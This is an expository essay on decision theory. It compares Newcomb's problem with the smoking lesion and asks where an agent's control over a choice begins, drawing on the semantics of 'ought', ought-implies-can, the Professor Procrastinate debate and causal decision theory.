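# What "Should" Means for a Decision-Maker: Where Control over a Choice Begins

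## Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the causes of a choice

Decision theory studies how someone should choose, given what she believes and wants. To work out what she should do, a theorist has to separate the facts that are up to her from those she must take as given. For example, she controls whether she carries an umbrella but not the weather. Separating them gets harder because her choices also have causes. Her genes and upbringing shape her brain, the state of her brain gives rise to desires, and those desires enter into her deliberation, which leads to a decision and then a movement of her hand. The *boundary of control* is the point in this chain where what she must take as given ends and what is up to her begins. Some philosophers place it at the act, others at the decision, and others as far back as the character or rule of reasoning that produced the decision. A few doubt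 that it has a single location.

For most choices, what someone should do does not depend on where her control begins. If it is going to rain, she should take an umbrella, whether she controls only her hand or her whole train of thought. Where control begins could matter only when something behind the choice also affects the outcome by a route that does not pass through the choice. Philosophers have two standard examples of this, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, and both are invented.

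### Two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, you face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before you came in, a predictor examined you and forecast your choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Such forecasts have been right 90% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. Knowing all this, should you take one box or both?

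The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a mathematician both men knew, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), where he wrote of "enormous confidence" in the predictor but gave no percentage. Schmidtz and Wright added the 90% figure in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* to have a number to calculate with.

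The argument for taking one box is that almost everyone who does so gets $1 million, while almost everyone who takes both gets $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the million is either already in the opaque box or not, and in either case you get $1,000 more by taking both. This second argument relies on *dominance*, which means that one option is better than the other in every state the world might be in.

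The order of events matters in Newcomb's problem. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) states conditions that other writers tend to leave unstated, including that the predictor fills the boxes before you start deliberating and that you then have ample time to think. If your thinking could still influence the predictor, reasoning your way to one box might help put the million there, and the two arguments would no longer conflict.

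### A lesion that causes smoking

The second case comes from a real dispute over the correlation between smoking and lung cancer. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a shared genetic cause might produce both. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but philosophers kept Fisher's suggestion as a thought experiment. Stern calls his version "Big Tobacco's Dream" in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*.

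*Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) gives a standard version of the smoking lesion problem. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smoking is correlated with lung cancer, but only because a certain condition (the "lesion") tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would enjoy smoking, and she would prefer to smoke whether or not she is going to get cancer. Should she smoke?

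Nozick had already used a similar case against the argument for one box. He discussed it again in 1974, when Martin Gardner printed Nozick's reply to readers' letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column in *Scientific American*. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S carried a gene for a disease that kills in one's thirties, and the same gene inclines people towards scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the inclination. The man mildly prefers graduate school to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because that would be a sign that T is his father and that he will live. Who his father is was settled long ago, and nothing the man does now can change it.

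### The chain and its side branch

Both stories run along the same chain of causes:

makeup → desire → deliberation → decision → act → consequences

"Makeup" stands for whatever was in place before the person began to think about this choice: genes, brain structure, character, habits of reasoning. In both stories a side branch leaves the chain at the makeup and never passes through the act:

- Newcomb's problem: makeup → prediction → contents of the opaque box
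- Smoking lesion: makeup (the lesion) → cancer

Nozick imagined the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain before making a prediction. The first arrow of the Newcomb branch therefore runs from your brain state to the prediction.

The makeup is therefore a *common cause*, meaning that it causes two other things and so makes them correlated, though neither of them causes the other. Stern's example is sunscreen and ice cream. Shops sell a lot of both on the same days because hot weather leads people to buy both, but using sunscreen doesn't make people want ice cream.

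Once you know that a day was hot, the sunscreen figures give you no further evidence about the ice cream. The weather is said to *screen off* one from the other. Likewise, Susan's smoking would be no further evidence about cancer if she knew whether she had the lesion, and your choice would be no further evidence about the box if you knew which brain state the predictor had found. But neither of you knows, so for both of you the act remains evidence about something it does not cause. Stern gives the general rule, which extends a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: two things should be correlated only if one causes the other, they share a cause, or you have already learned of some effect that both help to produce.

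There are two ways to suppose that an act happens. One is to *condition* on it, which means taking it as given and updating all one's other probabilities, including those of its causes. Conditioning on high sunscreen sales makes a hot day more probable, and therefore high ice-cream sales too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If one toss lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, although the first toss does not affect the second.

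An *intervention* sets something from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves their probabilities unchanged. Suppose a wholesaler buys up all the sunscreen in town on a day picked by lottery. Sunscreen sales soar, but the day is no more likely to be hot than any other, so you should expect no extra ice-cream sales. You can show this on a causal graph by erasing the arrow from weather to sunscreen. Stern describes another method, which leaves the arrow in place and adds a new cause. In the smoking case, this new cause is the "intervention to smoke". It is *exogenous* (it has no causes within the model), so it gives no evidence about the gene. This method works only while the person has no evidence about what she will end up doing.

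Each way of supposing goes with a theory of choice. Both theories rank acts by expected value, that is, by the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. They differ over which probability to use for a state of the world S when one considers an act A:

- conditioning: value of A = sum over S of P(S given A) × value of (A and S)
- intervention, where A has no effect on S: value of A = sum over S of P(S) × value of (A and S)

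Evidential decision theorists use the first formula because they count everything that an act indicates about the outcome. Causal decision theorists count only what the act causes. Their theory has several formulations, all of which lead to the same choices as the second formula in these two cases.

### The same sums twice

Suppose that in Susan's case half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and no one else does. Smoking has a utility of 1,000 for Susan, and cancer has a utility of −1,000,000. Among a thousand people, 450 smoke and have the lesion, and 50 smoke without it. A smoker therefore has the lesion with probability 90%, and an abstainer has it with probability 10%.

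Conditioning gives:

- smoking: 1,000 − 0.9 × 1,000,000 = −899,000
- abstaining: −0.1 × 1,000,000 = −100,000

For Newcomb's problem it gives:

- two boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000
- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

Intervening on the act leaves the probability of the lesion at one half whether or not Susan smokes. The expected value is then −499,000 for smoking and −500,000 for abstaining. If the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, the expected value is 501,000 for taking two boxes and 500,000 for taking one. Smoking and taking two boxes would each still be better by 1,000 at any other odds.

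| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | brain state that the predictor reads | lesion |
| Side branch | full or empty box | cancer or no cancer |
| Act with a sure gain of 1,000 | take both boxes | smoke |
| Conditioning | one box wins by 799,000 | abstaining wins by 799,000 |
| Intervention on the act | two boxes win by 1,000 | smoking wins by 1,000 |

Susan's figures are negative only because we count cancer as a loss. If we instead count good health as a gain of 1,000,000, her figures become 101,000 and 900,000, the same as in Newcomb's problem. Schmidtz and Wright use a single payoff table for both problems, in which a large M stands for the million or for escaping cancer, and a small K stands for the thousand or for the pleasure of smoking.

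The causal structure can match just as closely. Suppose half of all people have a certain brain state, and 90% of people with it take both boxes, as do 10% of people without it. If the predictor leaves the opaque box empty exactly when it finds that state, it is right 90% of the time. This case has the same causal structure as the smoking lesion, with the brain state in place of the lesion, taking both boxes in place of smoking, and the empty box in place of cancer.

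That 90% of people with the lesion smoke does not by itself mean that 90% of smokers have the lesion. If only one person in ten had it, there would be as many smokers with the lesion as without it, and smoking would raise the probability of cancer to only 50%. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with the corresponding point about the predictor. The even split makes the two percentages agree. But the two sums would still conflict at percentages far below 90%. Readers of *Scientific American* worked out that taking one box has the higher conditional value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

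### One box and a cigarette

Someone who conditions on the act in both cases will take one box and abstain from smoking, while someone who intervenes on it in both will take two boxes and smoke. Yet many people want to take one box and also smoke.

Opinion on the boxes is split. In the latest PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, carried out in 2020 and written up by Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 31% accepted or leaned towards one box and 39% two boxes, while 31% gave some other answer. Those are shares of 1,071 people. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* leave out another 714 who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The specialists lean much further one way: of 48 decision theorists in the survey, 73% chose two boxes and 21% one, by the count in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Outside the profession the balance has often tipped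 towards one box. Of the first 148 letters that readers sent to *Scientific American*, 89 were for one box and 37 for two. (The other writers proposed to cheat or objected to the set-up.)

The smoking lesion divides people far less than Newcomb's problem does. Egan thinks it clear that Susan should smoke. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, reports that almost everyone regards abstaining as the wrong advice. That is an impression, not a poll result, but if it is roughly right, most people who take one box would also smoke. Some theorists, such as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend both taking one box and smoking. They argue that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled.

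Some people who favor both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion may be reading different causal stories into the two problems. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two online experiments with a game-show version of Newcomb's problem, in which taking an offered $1,000 amounts to taking both boxes. In the first, 84 of 99 participants turned the money down. In the second, the researchers added a sentence saying that the predicting machine gathers its information before the show, and they quizzed participants on what happens when the machine is wrong. There, 61 of 92 took the money. The samples came from different recruitment sites, and each experiment excluded more than two thirds of its participants, mostly for failing checks, so the exact proportions are not very reliable. But the size of the change fits the researchers' guess that many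 one-boxers tacitly assume their choice affects the money.

With these stakes, even purely causal reasoning favours taking one box if you think there is more than a 1 in 800 chance that your choice influences the contents of the box, with the same 90% reliability. If it does, taking one box gains you 799,000, and if it does not, taking one box costs you 1,000. An equally small doubt that smoking is harmless would be enough to make Susan abstain. Someone who allows for this kind of doubt in Newcomb's problem but not in the smoking case will take one box and smoke, without holding any view about control.

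Without that doubt, anyone who would still take one box in Newcomb's problem but smoke in the smoking lesion case needs to explain why, as does anyone who insists that the two cases must be decided the same way. Nozick warned in his 1974 reply that one cannot settle a hard case just by pointing to a similar easy one, because whatever makes the hard case harder might also be a reason to decide it differently.

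A boundary of control might give a reason to treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently. If what is up to you begins with the act, the prediction and the lesion are both given, so you should take both boxes and smoke. If it begins further back and includes whatever the predictor read about you, the prediction follows from something that is up to you. The lesion might still be outside your control, as bad luck. But in the causal graph, the branches to the prediction and to cancer both start at the agent's makeup, which also leads to the act. A boundary can therefore justify taking one box and smoking only if there is a reason, other than wanting those two answers, to count what the predictor reads as up to the agent and the lesion as given.

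## What "should" says about someone who can still choose

The meaning of "should" might help show where a person's control begins. Philosophers who study the word mostly write "ought" instead, but the difference doesn't matter here.

### What Larry ought to do

The *evaluative* "should" is about what would be good, not about anyone's choice. Someone who says "There should be less suffering in the world" means that less suffering would be good, and need not have anyone in mind to reduce it. The *deliberative* "should" answers a person's own question of what to do.

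Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, separates the two with the story of Luckless Larry. Larry's parents and siblings have died, his wife has left him, he has lost his job and his health insurance, and he has just learned that he has kidney disease. If anyone deserves to win the lottery, Larry does, so in one sense he ought to win it. But if Larry came to you and asked what he ought to do, you wouldn't tell him to win the lottery. Schroeder gives five marks of the "ought" that Larry is asking about:

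- It bears directly on advice. Once you know what someone ought to do, you know what to advise.
- It closes deliberation. Once she knows what she ought to do, she has no further question about what to do.
- She is accountable if she does not do it.
- It implies "can", in the sense that she has the ability to do it.
- It is close to obligation, though not the same. Two obligations can conflict, whereas this "ought" gives a verdict with everything taken into account. And a person sometimes ought to do what she has no obligation to do.

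In Newcomb's problem the opaque box ought to be full, and in the smoking lesion case Susan ought not to have the lesion. Both claims are true in the evaluative sense but useless as advice. The claim "You ought to be the kind of person whom the predictor expects to take one box" is harder to classify. It would be good to be that kind of person when the predictor examines you, but whether the claim is also advice depends on whether being that kind of person is still up to you.

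Schroeder thinks that the word "ought" itself has two senses, and he supports this with grammar. The sentences "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" are equivalent if you replace "ought to" with "seemed to", but not if you replace it with "wants to", because then the first is about Bill's wishes and the second about Lucy's. Schroeder argues that the deliberative "ought" behaves like "wants". With "ought", the first sentence can be advice to Bill, but in his view the second cannot.

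Chrisman (2012), in *‘Ought’ and Control*, disagrees. "Control" in his title is a grammatical term for verbs such as "try", which need a subject who does the trying. If the deliberative "ought" were such a verb, its subject would always be an agent, but "Rump roast ought to cook slowly" is direct advice to a cook. A theatre director whose heroine has just kissed the wrong actor can also tell the cast that Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill. Chrisman adds that English has the noun "trier" but no "oughter". He prefers a single meaning for "ought" that context fills in, sometimes with norms for actions and sometimes with norms for how things should be. Finlay and Snedegar (2014), in *One Ought Too Many*, also defend a single meaning.

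The dispute matters more to linguists than to someone facing two boxes. Chrisman accepts that telling a person what to do differs from saying what would be good. He only denies that two senses of "should" explain the difference. But if the difference comes from context, we need to know what context adds.

### What the speaker holds constant

The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed the standard account of words such as "should", "must" and "can". Carr explains in *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory* that, on this account, context supplies a *modal base* and an *ordering source*. The modal base gives the possibilities that fit whatever the speaker holds constant. The ordering source is a list of aims or ideals that ranks those possibilities. One possibility ranks at least as high as another if it satisfies every item on the list that the other satisfies. "You should do A" is true if you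 do A in every top-ranked possibility, while "You can do A" is true if you do A in at least one possibility, whatever its rank.

David Lewis made the point about "can" with an example in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). An ape can't speak Finnish, but Lewis could, given his larynx and nervous system. But he had never learned the language, so anyone looking for an interpreter in Helsinki would have been right to say that he couldn't speak it. The two statements are consistent because the first depends only on his anatomy, while the second also depends on what he had learned.

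"Should" shifts in the same way. We can leave out probabilities by assuming that Newcomb's predictor never errs, and rank the possibilities by how much money you get.

| What the speaker holds constant | One box pays | Both boxes pay | You should take |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | both |
| The opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 | both |
| The prediction matches your choice | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | one |

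A speaker cannot hold constant both the contents of the box and the match, because that would leave only one act possible. If the box is empty and the prediction is correct, you will take both boxes and there is nothing left to advise. So anyone who gives advice here has to let one of the two vary. Someone who thinks that your control begins with the act will hold the contents constant. Someone who thinks that it reaches back to whatever the predictor read will hold the match constant and let the contents vary with you. For the deliberative "should", then, to fix the boundary of control is to fix what the word holds constant. (An evidential decision theorist also keeps the match, but as evidence, without claiming that the prediction is up to you.)

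Susan's case works the same way if we suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does. She should smoke if we hold constant whether she has the lesion, but she should abstain if we hold constant the match between lesion and smoking. Kratzer's account allows both readings and gives no reason to prefer either.

Some ways of holding facts constant are plainly mistakes. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, considers an ordinary smoker in the real world, where smoking causes cancer. If he is going to get cancer, he might as well smoke, since he enjoys it. The same is true if he is not going to get cancer. He will either get cancer or not, so it seems that he should smoke. Charlow compares this with an argument that the philosopher Michael Dummett set in a wartime air raid: if a bomb will kill you, precautions are useless, and if it won't, they are unnecessary.

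According to Charlow, the smoker's argument fails because whether he gets cancer is not independent of whether he smokes. The same reasoning looks sound in Susan's case, where smoking does not cause cancer, though her smoking is still evidence about cancer. Causal decision theorists think causal independence is enough to make the reasoning sound, and evidential decision theorists do not. The air raid comparison does not favor either view, because taking shelter both lowers your chance of dying and is evidence that you will live.

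The speaker also has to settle what counts as an option. In a puzzle Carr discusses, one of two envelopes, A or B, holds $10, and you have no idea which. Envelope C holds $9. If we rank possibilities by money, the best are those where you happen to pick the $10, so on Kratzer's account you should choose A or B. But almost anyone would tell you to take C. Cariani, Kaufmann and Kaufmann therefore proposed ranking the things you can knowingly do, which include taking envelope A but not taking the $10. C ranks highest because it guarantees $9, while neither of the others guarantees anything.

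Carr objects that this amendment builds a poor rule for choosing under uncertainty into the meaning of "should". If you are 97% confident that the $10 is in A, taking A is worth $9.70 on average, but under the amended account you should still take C, because A might be empty. She would let context determine the decision rule, along with the aims and the information. If she is right, a causal and an evidential decision theorist can mean the same thing by "should" and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, so studying the word will not show which of them is right.

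### "Ought" implies "can"

Schroeder's link between the deliberative "ought" and ability is a version of the old principle that if someone ought to do something, she can do it. One argument for this principle starts from deliberation. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who imagines a gale driving him towards the French coast. If he obviously has no control over where he lands, he can sensibly ask "Shall I land in France?" only as a request for a prediction, not as a question about what to do.

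Chrisman (2008), in *Ought to Believe*, mentions two apparent counterexamples to the principle, someone who ought to pick up a friend on time but has left too late, and a kleptomaniac who ought not to steal but cannot help it. A defender of the principle can answer that the late driver ought to have left earlier, when he still could, and that we blame him for not doing so. The kleptomaniac is a harder case, because whether she "can" refrain from stealing depends on what we mean by the word. She is physically able to leave the goods on the shelf, and would if she firmly decided to, but she has trouble making that decision.

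*Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* gives the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji's moderate version of the principle. A person ought to do something only if she has the opportunity, is physically and psychologically able to do it, and accomplishing it is not strictly out of her control. Haji adds that she may also need the motivation and the know-how. Each further condition reduces what she ought to do. Know-how is the condition Lewis doesn't meet for speaking Finnish, since he only had the larynx for it, while a kleptomaniac who knows how to leave things alone perhaps lacks the psychological ability.

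The smoking lesion problem needs a lesion that inclines Susan towards smoking but leaves her able to refuse. If the lesion compelled people to smoke, "should abstain" would not be true of anyone who had it, whatever the probabilities were. In the version with numbers, one person in ten with the lesion abstains, so having it does not by itself make someone unable to abstain.

Even the moderate principle does not apply to every "ought". Chrisman notes that a doctor can correctly tell a patient that he ought to have lower blood pressure, although nobody can lower their blood pressure just by deciding to. In Chrisman's view, an "ought" presupposes control only when it is about what to do, not what state to be in. He counts believing something as being in a state. You ought to believe that you are reading, but you couldn't make yourself believe that the United States is still a British colony,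 whatever the reward.

That bears on the boundary because beliefs and desires come before the decision that leads to an act. If control over something means being able to do it for a reward, most beliefs and desires count as given. In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore draws the line further back. He argues that people have as much control, in the sense that matters, over the beliefs, desires and intentions they form in response to reasons as over their voluntary acts. He concludes that when we work out what someone ought to do, we should not treat it as fixed that she will form certain attitudes of this kind.

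Neither view requires the choice to be uncaused. Suppose the laws of nature and the state of the world last week determine that Susan will smoke. If we held all of that constant when judging what she can do, she could not abstain, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever do anything except what they actually do. "Should" would become useless too, because the modal base would contain only one possibility. That possibility would automatically rank highest, so everyone would always be doing what they should.

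Advice and deliberation need a base that includes more options, so they have to leave out some of the facts that determine the choice. Susan knows how to leave a cigarette in its packet, nothing would stop her, and she can weigh the reasons for doing so. In that sense, abstaining is an option for her even if her brain state settles what she will decide. Her case also differs from that of Hare in the gale, because the causes of her smoking work through her decision, while the wind takes Hare to France whatever he decides.

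Some philosophers reply that this sense of "can" is too weak. If the past settles what Susan will decide, they say, she has no real alternative, so "ought implies can" makes it false that she ought to abstain. Others answer that a person asking what to do wants to know which of the acts within her abilities is best, and that this question has an answer even if her choice has causes. Still, the reply shows that we cannot use "ought implies can" to find the boundary of control. To apply it, we must first decide which facts to hold constant when we say what someone can do, and that already requires a view about the boundary.

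### Professor Procrastinate

Ethicists dispute the boundary of control in a case that involves no predictor. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it. If he accepts and writes the review, the outcome has a value of 10. If he declines, someone less expert will write it, and the value is 5. If he accepts and never writes it, the value is 0. He is able to write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. The dispute is over whether he should accept.

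Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made this version of the case well known in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith, and notes that writers on the subject seem to assume that people can do things they will not do. Everyone in the dispute agrees about the values, what the professor can do and what he would do, but they disagree about whether he must now take his later idleness as given.

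*Actualists* take it as given that he would not write the review. Accepting would therefore lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 5, so they conclude that he should decline. *Possibilists* don't treat his failure to write it as fixed, because writing it will be up to him when the time comes. They conclude that he should accept, since the best course open to him over his life starts with accepting.

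The usual complaint about actualism is that it excuses him too easily. He escapes a duty because he is lazy, while a more diligent colleague with the same invitation would have to accept. Actualists can answer that he is still at fault. Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, define actualism as the view that someone ought to do a thing if and only if what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did not. By this test, he ought to accept and write, because doing both is worth 10 and whatever would happen otherwise is worth at most 5. So he does wrong by not doing both.

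But now he ought to accept and write, and he also ought to decline, though he cannot do both. If someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them, then he ought to accept as well as decline, and the two verdicts contradict each other. Jackson and Pargetter reject that principle. In their view, whether he should accept and whether he should accept and write are different questions with different alternatives, and an answer to one need not apply to the other. Their position is consistent, but it fits badly with the idea that "ought" settles what to do, because a man who ought to do each of two incompatible things still has to decide between them.

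Possibilists avoid the contradiction, but if the professor accepts because they tell him to, the result is worth 0, the worst of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia's other example is a guest who could go to an ex-partner's wedding and be pleasant, but who would get drunk and ruin it. Possibilists reply that they never recommended accepting without writing, or going and getting drunk. They can add that *if* the professor is not going to write the review, he ought to decline. So a friend who is sure he won't write it may advise him to decline, even though he ought to accept and write it. Someone who shares Schroeder's view will find this reply awkward, because it separates what a person ought to do from what others should advise him to do.

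Cohen and Timmerman object to actualism for a different reason, which leads them to a third view. Actualists treat what the professor would do if he accepted as a fixed fact, but he sometimes has control over it. Suppose that he would accept with only a vague intention to write the review at some point, and so would never write it. Suppose also that if he resolved now to write it on the day the book arrives, he would stick to that plan. Then he can now make it true that he would write the review if he accepted, so his idleness shouldn't be treated as given.

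Portmore's *securitism* takes account of this. Roughly, the professor's options are the courses of action he can secure by forming some intention now. If resolving to write the review would work, accepting and writing is one of his options, and he should take it. If he would abandon any resolution he made today, he cannot now secure the review and should decline. PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* uses a broader definition, on which someone could do something if a schedule of intentions available to her from now on would lead her to do it. On that definition, the professor could write the review even if today's resolution would fade, since he could form a new intention next month. Securitists hold his later intentions constant except where his present ones would change them.

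*Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015) classes securitism as a species of actualism, and the complaint about leniency applies to it too. Two professors may both be inclined to put off the work, though only the first would keep a resolution made today. Securitists say that the first must accept and that the second, whose character is worse, may decline without doing anything wrong. They can answer that a vice, like a lack of training, may limit what someone can now bring about, and that we can still criticise the second professor for his vice. If he does accept, he will be able to write the review once the book is on his desk, and he will be in the wrong each day that he doesn't.

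Others, known as hybridists, think the argument treats two questions as one. They distinguish a moral "ought", which makes no allowance for a person's failings, from a practical "ought", which takes them as given. As Timmerman explains, in the practical sense a person sometimes ought to do something wrong now to keep herself from doing something worse later. On this view, it would be morally wrong for the professor to decline, but still sensible. This accommodates both intuitions. It also separates Schroeder's marks, since accountability goes with the moral "ought" and advice with the practical one.

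All these views assume there is a fact about what the professor would do if he accepted. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think a free choice requires an open future, in which there may be no such fact yet. One could then use the chance, p, that he would write the review. Accepting is worth 10 × p on average and declining is worth 5, so he should accept if p is more than one half. To estimate p, he would have to check his own record, much as Newcomb's predictor would.

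## The view that control begins with the act

Causal decision theorists hold that control begins with the act. They count the act and its effects as up to you and take everything else as given, so they tell Susan to smoke and you to take both boxes.

This view fits how people usually choose, which is to bring something about. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco, 2023) gives the example of an expensive watch. Learning that your watch is a Rolex and not a Timex is good evidence that you are rich, since mostly rich people buy Rolexes. But buying a Rolex makes you poorer. Nobody who wanted more money would buy one just to have that evidence, and causal decision theorists think that giving up smoking to get evidence about a lesion is the same mistake.

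Advice from someone better informed seems to support them too. A friend who can see into the opaque box and wants you to get as much money as possible will hope that you take both boxes, whether she sees a million dollars there or nothing. A doctor who knew whether Susan had the lesion would have no medical reason, either way, to warn her against smoking.

### Weighing causal hypotheses

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave the view a precise form. When someone weighs a major decision, Gibbard and Harper observe, it is rational for her to ask of each act what would happen if she did it. Her answers are *counterfactuals*, statements of the form "If I were to do A, then O would happen". The value of an act depends on how probable she finds them:

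- value of A = sum over outcomes O of P(if I did A, O would happen) × value of O

Causal decision theorists evaluate the counterfactuals by keeping everything before the act as it was and asking what would have followed if the act had been different. This rules out *backtracking*, or reasoning from an act back to its causes. We sometimes backtrack in ordinary talk, as in "If you had taken one box, the predictor would have seen it coming, so the box would have been full."

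David Lewis used a different formula in his 1981 paper "Causal Decision Theory". He started from what he called *dependency hypotheses*. Each one is a complete account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, sets out the resulting rule, which amounts to this:

- value of A = sum over hypotheses K of P(K) × value of (A and K)

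The probability of K is unconditional, as in the earlier formula for interventions. Lewis called this essential, in a passage that Neal quotes.

*Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, uses an example to show why the hypotheses have to be about how outcomes depend on acts. A man in a car park tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. A new windshield costs $1,000. Whether the windshield ends up broken or intact, she will be $10 richer if she hasn't paid. But she should obviously pay, because what happens to the windshield depends on whether she does.

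Suppose she is 90% sure that he will keep his word. She thinks there is a 5% chance that he will smash the windshield whatever she does, and a 5% chance that he will leave it alone whatever she does. By Lewis's formula, paying is worth −10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −60, and not paying is worth −0.95 × 1,000 = −950. In Newcomb's problem, you are sure that your choice has no effect on the box, so the only hypotheses left are that the box is full and that it is empty, whatever you do. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under either hypothesis.

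### When you know what your friend would say

Spencer and Wells agree that you should take both boxes, but they reject the usual argument for it. That argument relies on *causal dominance*, the principle that you should never choose an option if another one is better in every state of the world that you cannot influence. They think this principle fails in the following case.

You can press a white button or a black button, with either hand. One button wins $100 and the other wins nothing, and you get an extra $5 for using your right hand. A predictor has tried to put the $100 behind the button you won't press. It scanned only half of your brain, so it correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses but only 50% of left-handed ones. Wherever the money is, pressing a given button with your right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with your left. But people who use their left hand win $50 on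 average, compared with $15 for people who use their right. Spencer and Wells say you should use your left hand.

They then have to explain why you shouldn't take just one box for the same sort of reason. Their explanation starts from an option's *actual value*, the value of the outcome that would result from choosing it. In one sense, you always ought to choose the option with the highest actual value, but usually you can't follow that advice because you don't know which option it is. This is the case with the three envelopes, so you should settle for the certain $9.

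Spencer and Wells propose that if you can know which option has the highest actual value, and could still know it on the supposition that you will choose it, you should choose it. In Newcomb's problem, you can know that taking both boxes has the highest actual value, even though you don't know whether that value is $1,000 or $1,001,000. Supposing that you will take both makes the million seem less likely, but you remain just as sure that taking one would get you less. With the buttons, you have no such knowledge, because if you are about to press white with your right hand, you have good reason to think that the $100 is behind black.

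This strengthens the case for following the friend's advice. A better-informed friend would often tell you to do something you can't identify on your own, such as choosing the envelope with the $10. In Newcomb's problem, you already know what she would say, so you can follow her advice without hearing it.

Spencer and Wells say that a one-boxer can resist the argument only by denying that we objectively ought to maximise actual value. Arif Ahmed, a one-boxer, suggested a substitute to them, which is roughly the value you would expect from an option if you knew every fact about which your choice gives you no evidence. They test it on a case with two boxes, A and B, that hold $100 between them and an envelope that holds $40. A predictor put all $100 in box B if it expected you to take box A, all of it in box A if it expected you to take box B, and half in each if it expected you to take the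 envelope. Suppose box A holds the $100. Spencer and Wells say that the objectively best choice is surely box A. By Ahmed's measure, it is the envelope, because your choice is evidence about where the $100 is.

That is a real drawback of Ahmed's proposal. But Spencer and Wells define actual value by counterfactuals that don't backtrack, so they hold the contents of the box constant when they ask what you would get by taking only that box. Someone who thinks the prediction is up to you will say that if you took one box, the million would be there. On her view, taking both boxes does not have the highest actual value. The argument works against a one-boxer who agrees that control begins with the act, but not against one who thinks it begins earlier. Spencer's later paper, *An argument against causal decision theory* (2022), uses a principle about rational preferences to oppose the theory itself.

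### Susan from outside and from inside

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes an *act*, which we see from outside, from an *action*, which the agent sees from inside. To a nurse who sees Susan light a cigarette, her smoking is an event with causes, so the nurse should think it more likely that Susan has the lesion. Susan sees her smoking as something she sets by choosing, and she wants to know what would follow from each choice.

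Pearl writes the probability of cancer from the inside view as P(cancer | do(smoke)). As Stern points out, this is the probability of cancer on the supposition that someone intervenes to bring about smoking, though it looks like an ordinary conditional probability. With the figures used earlier, P(cancer | smoke) is 90% and P(cancer | do(smoke)) is 50%.

In 1994 Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the debate between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced. Both sides can calculate by conditioning, but they differ over whether to condition on the event of smoking or on an action to bring it about. If Susan believes that her choice is an intervention, and so not influenced by the lesion, then choosing to smoke gives her no evidence about the lesion, and even the evidential formula favours smoking. If she believes that her choice is an effect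 of the lesion, the same formula favours abstaining. On this account, the two sides disagree less about how to choose than about what the chooser believes about her own choice.

Susan seems to have no good reason to believe her choice is an intervention. People with the lesion smoke far more often than people without it. If all their choices had been interventions, smoking would have been equally common in both groups. So Susan must either think she is an exception or treat her choice as an intervention while she decides, even though she knows it probably isn't one. The predictor's 90% record creates the same problem for anyone facing the two boxes.

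Still, intervening gives the causal answer in cases that look quite different from the smoking lesion. Stern describes a planet where two genetic conditions both make people short. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Smoking is harmless. Muggsy knows he is short, but not which condition he has. He dislikes smoking and would hate to get cancer.

If Muggsy abstains, he has some evidence that he lacks the smoking gene, which makes the cancer gene a more likely explanation for his being short. Conditioning on his act therefore gives him a reason to smoke cigarettes he doesn't enjoy. If he conditions on an intervention instead, abstaining is no evidence about either gene, so he no longer has that reason to smoke.

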